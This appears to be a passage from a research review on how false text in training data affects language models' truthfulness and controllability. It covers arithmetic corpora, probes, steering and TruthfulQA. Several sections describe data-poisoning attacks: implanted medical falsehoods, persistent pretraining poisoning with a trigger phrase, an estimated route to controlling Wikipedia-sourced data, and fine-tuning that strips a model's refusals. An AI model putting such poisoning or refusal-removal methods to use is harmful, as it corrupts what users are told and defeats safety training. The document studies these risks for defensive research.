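In the example, this gives 50 / (50 + 10 × 5), or 50%. The correction matters a lot in practice. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution to the one in its corpus in 87% of comparisons. However, the correct solution's share was 59% when measured against all possible errors. Smaller models trained on the same corpus also preferred the correct solution in most comparisons, but they showed no preference for truth on the corrected measure.

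If a model gives 102 half the probability for 17 × 6 and splits the other half among ten wrong answers, a chatbot that always writes the most probable answer will write 102 every time. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions in this way, 53% were right after training on random errors and 36% after training on a consistent false rule. Scattered errors can therefore do little damage to the top answer even if the model doesn't favour the truth. They would do more damage if the chatbot picked answers at random according to their probabilities, because it would then get 17 × 6 wrong half the time.

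### Random, consistent and predictable errors

Krestnikov repeated the experiment with five larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on problems that were not in the training text. In another version, each wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten offsets. The last digit of one number in the problem determined the offset, so a model could learn to predict the error.

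| Wrong half of the training text | Share for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| Errors that depend on one digit of the problem | 43.1% to 44.7% |
| None (all solutions correct) | 96.4% to 99.0% |

The models slightly preferred the truth to random errors but did not prefer it to a consistent false rule. Model size made little difference within this range. A model trained only on correct solutions (last row) loses just a few points on the same measure, so the low figures in the rows above come from the false text.

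The third row isn't enough to show that the models preferred false answers. The correct answer still had 64% to 72% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the table of offsets predicted. The models gave the probability outside this pair to other wrong answers, perhaps because they were less sure of the arithmetic. When the offset depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share rose from its level in the third row to 48% or 49%. When the offset depended on the numbers in a way that no model learned, the share was 53% to 56%, about the same as for random errors. The predictability of the errors seems to matter, but the experiment can't show why.

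Consistency alone doesn't fully explain the results either. One consistent rule added the same amount to the first multiplication in every problem, yet the correct answer still had a 56% share against it in the 86-million-parameter model. Krestnikov hasn't tested an explanation for this exception. A test on Wikipedia text supported the main result. After training on a mix of original paragraphs and copies that consistently changed France to Japan and Paris to Tokyo, models preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. The simple comparison is fair here because each paragraph had only one false version.

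The corrected measure also led Krestnikov to withdraw three claims made in the first version of the paper. The first was that the preference for truth grows as the false system gets more complex. Going from one false rule to two had raised the score on simple comparisons from 47% to 79%, but the corrected share stayed at 48%. The second was that models prefer a consistent false rule to the truth. They had appeared to because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text is more probable. The third was that models of every size prefer the truth to random errors. The paper now presents the theory in its title, that models favour truth because it is easier to compress, only as a motivation for the experiments and not as a finding.

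### How common the false version is

When false statements in the training text follow a consistent rule, the model's answers depend heavily on how often the true and false versions appear. In a model with 3.5 million parameters, the false answer won 53% of comparisons when 50% of the corpus was false, and 72% when 60% was false. It won 85% at 70% false text and 90% at 80%.

If the effect is about the same in the other direction, a filter could help a lot without catching every copy of a misconception. If a corpus has 100 pages that state a fact correctly and 100 that repeat the same mistake, deleting 75 of the false pages leaves 20% of the pages on the subject false. The model should then prefer the mistake in roughly 10% of comparisons instead of half. If the filter also deletes 50 of the correct pages, a third of the remaining pages are false, and the figure would be closer to 20%. A filter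 that deletes both kinds equally often would not change the model's preference. These estimates come from a tiny model of arithmetic, so they are only a rough guide.

Random errors had a weaker effect. With two random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer's share in the 86-million-parameter model was 45%, compared with the 33% expected from frequency alone. With four, the share was 36%, compared with an expected 20%.

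Arithmetic is a favourable case for truth because a model can learn a general procedure that gives the right answer to new problems, which it can't do for facts such as the capital of France. Krestnikov also measured only the models' answers, and did not use probes or try to correct the models afterwards. A model could represent which solutions are correct, as the truth co-occurrence hypothesis predicts, and still assign half of the probability to false ones because they make up half of its corpus.

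### False text in pretraining

AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) describes how Alber, Yang and colleagues implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Even a small amount could lead to models that endanger patients. Clinicians judged how harmful the models' passages were without knowing which model had written them. These judgments cover what the models wrote, so they don't show whether the models could still recognise the false claims as false.

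Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether a false belief from pretraining survives post-training. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from a simulated attacker. For the attack on beliefs, they chose 50 product comparisons and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas or California is larger. They wrote conversations in which an assistant always favoured the chosen product or the false answer.

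After pretraining, the models were trained for helpfulness and safety with supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Compared with models that hadn't seen the attacker's text, they still more often assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the correct one, including on reworded questions. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and made up areas for both. Each comparison has only two possible outcomes, so splitting the probability among many errors can't inflate this result.

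If the attacker's text was evenly divided, each comparison had about a million tokens, probably far more than most real misconceptions would get in a corpus of this size. Zhang and colleagues tested only one amount of false-belief text. They varied the amount for a different attack, in which a secret phrase makes the model write gibberish, and that attack survived post-training even at 0.001% of the corpus. A false belief might need more text, because the corpus also contains correct statements that contradict it.

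Ordinary post-training left some of the false facts in place, but none of it targeted them, so the experiment does not show that they are hard to correct. The researchers did not test whether the models recognised the answers as false.

Zhang and colleagues expect such text to pass most filters, and estimate that an attacker who edited Wikipedia at the right times could control up to 0.27% of OLMo's pretraining data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) considers the same risk on ordinary websites where outsiders can add content, and models whether that content survives text extraction and quality filtering.

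### Further training on false facts

Developers also update finished models by training them on new text, a process called continual pretraining. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) used it to study what happens when a model that has already learned a fact is repeatedly trained on a false version. The researchers paired 52 facts with plausible false alternatives, such as naming the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal. They wrote each version as news, encyclopaedia entries, forum posts, social media captions and academic text, then trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on different mixtures of these texts.

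The table shows how often the models gave the false answer. It also shows how much higher the correct answer scored than the false one, on average, near the end of the network. A negative number means the false answer scored higher.

| False share of the new text | False answers | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27% to 33% | about −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | about −4.5 |
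| 100% | over 55% | about −7.3 |

The paper's abstract reports false answers above 55% for the 50% mixture too, but its detailed results give the lower figure. So fewer than half of the answers were false even with equal amounts of true and false text, probably because the models had learned the correct facts in their original pretraining. Roughly 25% to 35% of answers were unclear in every mixture, so the false text mostly replaced correct answers with false ones instead of making the models less certain. The change was often sudden, and a model could give the correct answer for many training steps before switching to the false one within a few.

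Churina and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to find where in the network the answer changed. It applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations, which gives an estimate of the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. When at least 50% of the training text was false, the preference for the false answer appeared mainly in the late layers, from about the 25th of 36. The layer where this happened varied widely between facts. On a question about the zebra and the okapi, the model favored the false answer as early as layer 9, while on another it favored the cheetah over the tiger until layer 26.

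This might mean the early layers still contain the truth and only the last steps go wrong. The researchers tested a similar idea by replacing the altered model's activations at one layer with those of a clean model. This restored the correct preference in up to 57% of cases, mostly when they replaced late layers. But the correct information came from the clean model, so the test doesn't show that the altered model still had it. Replacing activations near the end of a network is also close to replacing the answer itself. The more strongly a model preferred the false answer, the less the replacement helped.

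The experiment is also an extreme version of an update, because the new text contained only statements about the chosen facts. After more than about 1,000 steps, some models repeated the false answer but could no longer explain it coherently, so some of the later results may reflect general damage to the model. Scores on a test of common sense fell sharply, but scores on TruthfulQA and on a benchmark of helpful and harmless answers did not change significantly in six of eight comparisons. A developer who relied on those two benchmarks could easily miss the false facts.

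Churina and colleagues measured the models' answers and the internal preferences behind them. They did not train a probe to separate true from false statements in general or try to correct the models with further training.

### From a direct answer to a decision

A model that answers a direct question falsely may still use the fact correctly in other tasks. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained control models on the same number of statements giving the true capital.

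The researchers then used the models in a guessing game in which a simple program tries to find a country's capital among eight cities. The program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities, and picks the city that best fits the answers. The questions are chosen so that the program can still find the capital if one answer is wrong. The rule for picking a city is fixed, so the program's choice can change only if the model's answers change. The table shows five of the eight models. In the last two columns, the first figure is for the control model and the second for the model trained on false statements.

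| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Game ends on the false capital | Game ends on the true capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 100% | 7% → 21% | 57% → 34% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 97% | 2% → 5% | 91% → 88% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99% | 1% → 3% | 96% → 88% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 99% | 3% → 13% | 88% → 62% |
| Kimi-Linear, 48 billion | 96% | 3% → 6% | 84% → 79% |

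The models almost always preferred the false capital when asked directly, but the game rarely ended on it. The ability to recover from one error explains only part of this gap. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model favoured the answer that fit the false capital 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for the control models.

A likely reason is that the models tied the false fact to particular wording. In the Qwen2.5 runs for which the paper gives the full training recipe, the false statements used only five sentence patterns, and the direct test asked the models to complete similar sentences. The models had learned that Paris is the capital of France from far more varied text, and that training could still influence their answers to an unfamiliar kind of question.

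The opposite mismatch also occurred with 500 false statements per country, when some models still preferred the true capital if asked directly but gave worse answers in the game. In the smallest model, a correct choice changed to the false capital in 63 games, and 26 of these involved facts the model still got right on the direct test. Ordinary differences between two truthfully trained models would account for about three. The false text had almost eliminated the model's preference for the true capital on these facts without reversing it, and the direct test missed this change because it records only which answer the model prefers.

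In Gemma 2, the loss of accuracy was also much larger than the rise in false capitals. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the program may pick a third city that best fits the mixture. A developer who checked only for the false claim would therefore underestimate the damage.

### When the number fades but the story stays

The capital experiment used artificial sentences, so Tian and Rizoiu also trained a Qwen model on real misinformation. Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had actually reported taking legal action, which included cautions, against 183 people. They had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

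False passages made up under 2% of the training text. The researchers asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires without mentioning the false claim. After this training, 15 of 36 answers stated that police had made arrests for arson, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the original figure of 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

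A further experiment varied the number and the wording separately. When passages described "arrests for arson", the model repeated that claim in 58% of its answers if the number given was 24 and in 67% if it was 183. When passages described charges over alleged offences, the model never mentioned arson arrests, whichever number was given. The false claim therefore came from the wording. Fact-checkers often focus on numbers because they are easier to verify, but a filter that removed only posts with the wrong number would keep posts that combined the right number with the false arson claim.

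The study covers one claim and a few training runs, and the results varied widely between runs. In three runs with the original false posts, the arson claim appeared in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers. Even models trained on corrected posts often gave the wrong number of people charged.

### Whether the model still recognises the falsehood

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested something none of these measurements shows, which is whether a model that repeats a falsehood can still tell that it is false. They used Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been post-trained. For each of 24 false facts, they had a language model write 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that agreed with the fact and supplied supporting details. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and trained a separate model on each fact.

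The resulting models used the false facts in new tasks. One that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F also used the higher temperature when writing software for an oven. Telling the models that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles barely reduced the false answers. For most facts, neither a debate with another model nor more time to reason helped much. When asked to find the error in a text containing the false fact, the models usually missed it unless the fact was very implausible.

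Probes gave a similar result. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the new facts. Except for the least plausible facts, it mostly classified the false version as true and the true version as false. This is a serious problem for steering, because if a false statement falls on the true side of a truth direction, pushing the model along that direction won't correct the statement and might reinforce it.

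But the distinction had not disappeared completely. In a smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find the implanted falsehoods identified most of them but failed on the most plausible ones, which were false reports of recent events. The synthetic documents also used unusually many words for surprise, so some of the successful probes may have detected the writing style instead of falsehood.

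A model trained on a very implausible claim can rely on it in some contexts and recognise it as false in others. One model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Better prompting might therefore help with such claims.

The variety of the documents seems to explain much of the difference from the capital experiment. Slocum and colleagues found that false facts carried over to new contexts better when the documents were diverse than when they were paraphrases of one description. Web text about popular misconceptions is closer to the diverse documents, because many people explain the misconceptions in their own words. Nearly every developer removes duplicates, but this would delete only copied posts and leave the separately written explanations.

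Training models against their own beliefs can induce misalignment, according to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which compares training on answers that state false outcomes with training on answers that state true ones. This concern applies mainly to training after a model has learned the truth, because early in pretraining it has learned few facts that false text could contradict.

Slocum and colleagues measured recognition and how well prompts and debate corrected the false facts. They did not test whether further training on the truth would remove the false facts.

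### Correcting the fact and correcting its use

Tian and Rizoiu tested this with the false capitals. Further training on text that left out the false statements did not help. In one set of runs, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. But training on the true capitals restored correct answers to direct questions.

Whether correction also restored the models' ability to use the facts depended on how the falsehoods had entered the training text. When false statements had been added alongside true ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital in 99% of direct comparisons, and the game ended on it 83% of the time, compared with 89% before correction. When false statements had replaced the true ones, at least 96% of the corrected models' direct answers were right, but the game ended on the true capital only 11% of the time, slightly worse than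 guessing. Models that had started from truthful training and then received the same correction reached 88%.

The old falsehood did not cause these failures, since only 25 of 825 games ended on the false capital and the models' yes-or-no answers were close to random. After the correction, the models could state the fact directly again, but they had apparently lost the ability to answer yes-or-no questions about it. A developer who checked only the direct answers would have considered the correction a success.

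This is the most direct evidence here that false training text can make a model harder to correct, but it comes from three runs of one small model, and the size of the effect varied greatly between runs. Tests on larger models from other families could not confirm it, because the correction damaged the models' performance in the game even after truthful training. Correction mostly worked in the version with true and false statements side by side, which is closer to a web corpus.

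### The experiment that seems to be missing

No published experiment appears to vary the share of false text in pretraining, give every model the same post-training, and then measure how well people can make each one tell the truth. Zhang and colleagues come closest. They put false statements into pretraining and tested the models after post-training, but they used only one amount of false text and did not try to correct the models' false beliefs. Churina and colleagues varied the amount, but in models that had already finished pretraining, and they did no post-training afterward.

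The existing experiments also mostly test models on the facts that the researchers falsified. A model trained on the claim that Berlin is the capital of France would be expected to get worse at naming the capital. The argument against filtering is that exposure to some falsehoods helps a model reject others, so a test of it has to measure how well the model recognizes and corrects falsehoods about facts that the researchers left alone. The TruthfulQA results from Churina and colleagues partly test this, because most of the benchmark's questions presumably had nothing to do with the 52 facts. The scores mostly did not change, so the false text brought no clear benefit there, but those models had no labels or later training to help them learn from it.

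## What released models represent and what they say

One step in the argument against filtering is that representing truth well makes a model easier to control. Researchers can test this step without varying the share of false text in pretraining, by studying released models that developers trained on ordinary web text, including its errors. Several of these models represent truth almost perfectly but are not easy to make truthful. They differ in many ways besides filtering, so they can't show what filtering causes, but they do show that recognizing truth is not enough for control.

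### TruthfulQA in 2021 and now

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. It tests for "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because they are probable in its training text. A wrong answer to 1,241 × 123 is a different kind of error, since it shows that the model has learned too little. Larger models should make fewer calculation errors but give more imitative falsehoods, because they imitate their training text better.

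The results fit this prediction. The best model, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 prompted to be truthful, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet. In most model families, the largest models were the least truthful. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

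The design made large models look somewhat worse than they were. To produce just over half of the questions, Lin and colleagues wrote candidates and discarded those that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, which favours models that say little. When answers had to be both true and informative, the best model scored 21% and the person 87%.

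The trend with size has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, introduced a version in which the model chooses between one true and one false answer. The creators judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on it. More capable models now tend to score higher, even among base models. Chat models still do much better than base models of similar general ability, which the creators take as a sign that post-training makes models more truthful. Cleaner corpora might explain part of the improvement in base models, but so might larger models, more training text or leaked benchmark questions.

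The scores are also less meaningful than they look. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Similarly, *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) classified the new version's answers as true or false with 68.9% accuracy from six features of their wording, such as length and the number of negations. According to the project's page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly unavoidable in a test of misconceptions.

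Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs whose correct answers were easiest to guess from the six features. On the 476 pairs that remained, those features did little better than chance. Fourteen open models ranked in nearly the same order on this set as on the full one, so TruthfulQA is probably better for ranking models than for measuring how truthful they are. It remains a standard test in research on open models. For leading commercial models, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a table of the safety results that developers publish. The table lists a newer factuality benchmark, SimpleQA, instead of TruthfulQA, and most of its entries are empty.

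### Steering towards true answers

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced the steering method that the 4chan experiment later used against toxicity. They trained a probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B, using 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA with each answer labeled true or false. The best probe classified 83.3% of new pairs correctly, but only about 32% of the model's own answers were true. The paper puts the gap between probe accuracy and the accuracy of written answers at about 40 percentage points.

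That figure overstates how much the model represents but does not express. A probe that guesses is right about half the time, but a model that writes its own answers to misleading questions can score lower. Some of the probe's accuracy may also come from style. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) found that a classifier scored 0.731 on TruthfulQA, where 0.5 is chance, because the true answers tend to be longer and more hedged.

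Li, Patel and colleagues steered the model towards true answers by shifting the activations of the 48 attention heads with the most accurate probes. They shifted each head by 15 times the standard deviation of its activations along its truth direction. They did the same with Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | True answers | True and informative | Loss on web text |
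|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% | 2.16 → 2.48 |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 2.63 → 3.36 |

Steering doubled Alpaca's share of true answers. In a separate test, steering LLaMA-7B along a random direction made almost no difference, so the effect depended on the direction, not just on disturbing the model.

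Steering raised Vicuna's loss considerably, by 0.73, which is more than the strongest steering raised loss in the 4chan experiment. Stronger steering also made models reply "I have no comment" more often, which the benchmark counts as truthful. Judging from the figures for Vicuna, about 16% of its answers were uninformative after steering, up from 7%.

Despite the higher loss, the same directions raised LLaMA-7B's MMLU score from 35.7% to 40.2% and slightly improved its results on two sets of factual questions unrelated to TruthfulQA. The model had therefore not lost knowledge, and the directions captured something more general than the style of TruthfulQA's answers.

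Prompting LLaMA-7B with example questions and answers worked about as well as steering. It raised the share of true answers to 49.5%, nearly all of them informative. Steering on top of the prompt added only four points. So LLaMA-7B, trained on a large amount of web text, had a usable truth direction, and both prompting and steering could partly correct its answers. There was no version of LLaMA trained on cleaner text, so the experiment can't show whether errors in the corpus helped or hindered this.

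### When a model represents truth but answers wrongly

*Structured but Silent* (2026) reviews several earlier studies in which activations carried correct information that the model's answers did not reflect. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) gives a particularly clear example. Laubrock tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, along with their post-trained versions, on public sets of simple statements. One set contained 748 pairs of negated statements about cities, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," which is true because Bokaro is in India. The prompt asked whether a statement was true or false, and Laubrock compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word.

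The measure of success is sensitivity, a concept from signal detection theory:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets more support for "True" than a randomly chosen false one, and z converts this probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 matches random guessing, and a negative d′ means the model tends to give false statements more support for "True" than true ones. With 748 pairs, the highest measurable d′ is 4.54.

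| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model, but only Qwen3 and OLMo 3 gave answers that matched. The OLMo 2 base model ranked a true statement above a false one about 71% of the time, and the Apertus base model did so only about 27%. The Gemma results are less reliable because the Gemma base models gave most of the probability to words other than "True" and "False".

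*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for gaps of this kind. One small model in that study answered "yes" every time it had to judge validity, so it was right half of the time. But it usually gave "yes" a higher probability relative to "no" when "yes" was correct (AUC 0.887). Only its threshold for saying "yes" was wrong, and a developer could correct most of its errors by moving that threshold.

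OLMo 2 and Apertus also had a bad threshold, since both base models answered "False" almost every time. But the threshold can't explain why Apertus gave false statements more support than true ones, because moving it doesn't change how the statements rank.

Laubrock also trained probes on simple statements without "not", such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied them to the negated statements. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, these probes tended to score false negated statements higher than true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43 respectively. The probe direction apparently encoded whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the negation. Steering along it would probably make answers about simple statements more accurate and answers about negated ones less accurate. Laubrock did not check whether the models' answers to individual statements followed this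 direction.

False text in the corpus is an unlikely cause of these errors, so removing it would probably not have helped. Few web pages place Bokaro in China, and the models had evidently learned where it is. They combined that fact incorrectly with "not" when they answered.

### What post-training changed

Public checkpoints from each stage of post-training show that supervised fine-tuning fixed the answers of both OLMo 2 and Apertus. Sensitivity rose from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54 in Apertus. Probes scored perfectly before and after, so a developer who looked only at probe results would have seen no improvement.

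Post-training did much less for a set of statements about varied facts. The OLMo 2 base model's answers on these (1.79) were already close to what a probe could extract (2.15), and post-training raised them only to 1.84. Post-training helped where the answers fell short of what the model represented, but not where the model lacked the knowledge.

To locate the repair, Laubrock ran the base model and replaced some of its activations with those of the fine-tuned model. At layer 16 of 32, it was enough to replace the activations for the answering instructions that followed the statement. This raised the OLMo 2 base model from 0.63 to 3.26 on a subset of the statements, about the level of the fine-tuned model. OLMo 2 and Apertus differed at earlier layers. The activations for the statement itself carried 82% of the repair at layer 12 of OLMo 2, but never more than 23% in Apertus. Fine-tuning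 therefore changed both how OLMo 2 represented the statement and how it produced an answer, although the perfect probe scores showed neither change.

Steering also depended on this training. After fine-tuning, a moderate push along the direction that separated true from false negated statements multiplied the odds of the correct answer by about 1.4 in Apertus and 2.9 in OLMo 2. The same push had no reliable effect in the base models, even though probes separated true from false statements perfectly. This evidence is only suggestive, because the base models also responded weakly to a direction chosen to match their own answers.

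Laubrock also asked the models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes could mostly distinguish the two, but the models answered poorly, and post-training lowered their sensitivity by 0.34 on average. The fine-tuning data may explain why post-training improved judgments of truth but not of authorship. OLMo 2's data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, and Apertus's contained about 2,300, but a search found no requests to judge whether a text was AI-written.

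To test this explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. Adding the judgments changed sensitivity from about zero to 2.18 on articles from a local newspaper and to −0.58 on chat messages. Sensitivity fell on chats because the features that mark AI-written news tend to mark human-written chats. Training on labelled falsehoods could backfire in the same way if they all came from one kind of source, such as conspiracy sites.

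### Why a probe's success can mislead

A probe is trained on hundreds of labelled examples of the distinction the researcher wants to draw, while a base model gets only a short question. Some of the gap between the probe's results and the model's answers may therefore arise because the question doesn't show the model how to use its information for the task. In the test of AI authorship, putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt improved the answers in most cases, but post-trained models still did worse than their base models.

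A probe can also succeed when the model doesn't recognize what the probe is meant to detect. For AI authorship, a classifier that only counted words did as well as the probes or better. Probes trained on news articles got the order of chat messages wrong. A high score on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence that a model has a general concept. The negated statements show that this applies to truth probes too.

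Comparisons between probes and a model's answers often measure the two on different scales. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with a score of 98.2%, while the model's written answers detected 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points, but the first figure measures how well the probe ranks cases, and the second is the share of hazards caught at one threshold. A fair comparison would set the probe's threshold so that it raised as many false alarms as the model did. The gap would probably still be large. The paper also concludes that methods that act on the model's internal workings could not correct the errors.

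### Why these models can't isolate the effect of filtering

The differences between base models don't show whether filtering the corpus helps or hurts. The Apertus 1.5 base model gave the worst answers about negated statements, and the first version of Apertus had a toxicity filter. But OLMo 3 answered perfectly, even though its developers discarded most of their web pool.

Neither comparison is informative, because the models also differ in size, architecture, languages and amount of training text. Laubrock suspects that Qwen3 and OLMo 3 did well because their pretraining data included text resembling instructions. This seems more plausible than either explanation based on filtering, but only new pretraining runs could test it.

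### Recognising harmful requests while complying

Fine-tuning can also make a model stop refusing harmful requests even though it still distinguishes them internally from harmless ones. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) took three post-trained models that normally refuse to write malicious code and fine-tuned each on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. Afterwards, the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in a standard test. Yet probes on their late layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.97, about as well as before.

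The researchers trained new probes for each fine-tuned model, so the result shows that information about harm was still present, but not that the model represented it in the same way as before. Harmful and harmless requests may also differ in vocabulary, so a classifier based on words alone might have done well too. Even so, fine-tuning almost eliminated refusals without making harmful requests harder to recognise, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that good recognition ensures control.

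The beginning of an answer can also mislead. For 32 of 110 harmful requests, one of the fine-tuned models had a probability above 90% of opening with a refusal, but in 22 of these cases it went on to produce harmful content. Truthfulness tests like Laubrock's, which measure only the next word, can mislead in the same way, because a model might correctly answer "False" and then write an explanation that assumes the claim is true.

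Tian and colleagues reduced the problem by training the models on complete refusals during the harmful fine-tuning, while keeping the probabilities for the first word of an answer close to those of the original model. This lowered the compliance rate by 72 percentage points on average. The models could already recognise harm, so the improvement came from training what they wrote.

### Which examples give a good steering direction

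How well steering works also depends on the examples that define the direction. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best examples are those the model saw in fine-tuning. They studied refusal in Tülu 3 8B, whose fine-tuning data are public, and in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which, as far as is known, was not trained on any of the datasets they used. They took 128 requests with refusals and 128 with compliant answers from each dataset, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the direction.

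The table shows how often steering could change a model's response from compliance to refusal or the reverse, averaged over both kinds of change. A prompt counted as changed if any of the tested steering strengths changed the response without producing nonsense.

| Source of examples | In Tülu's fine-tuning data | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 99.0% | 96.0% |
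| WildJailbreak | Yes | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| CoCoNot | Yes | 92.4% | 86.7% |
| CoCoNot, unused part | No | 92.8% | 88.7% |
| HH-RLHF | No | 97.7% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 92.9% | 79.4% |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 73.0% | 66.7% |

Bodin and colleagues conclude that a model's own fine-tuning data give stronger steering. The three datasets that Tülu was trained on did better on average, but the detailed results don't support this explanation. HH-RLHF, which was not in Tülu's data, beat two of the three that were. The same three datasets also beat the others on average on Llama, by an even larger margin. The two parts of CoCoNot give the cleanest comparison because they come from the same source, and the part that Tülu was trained on did no better than the other part. The quality of the examples seems to matter more than whether the model has seen them.

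This result is mildly encouraging for a developer who filters. If it also held for truth, the developer could compute a truth direction from a good set of true and false statements that were never in the corpus. But both models had received ordinary pretraining and safety training, so they already had some basis for separating the two kinds of request. A pretraining filter would change that basis, and the study did not vary it.
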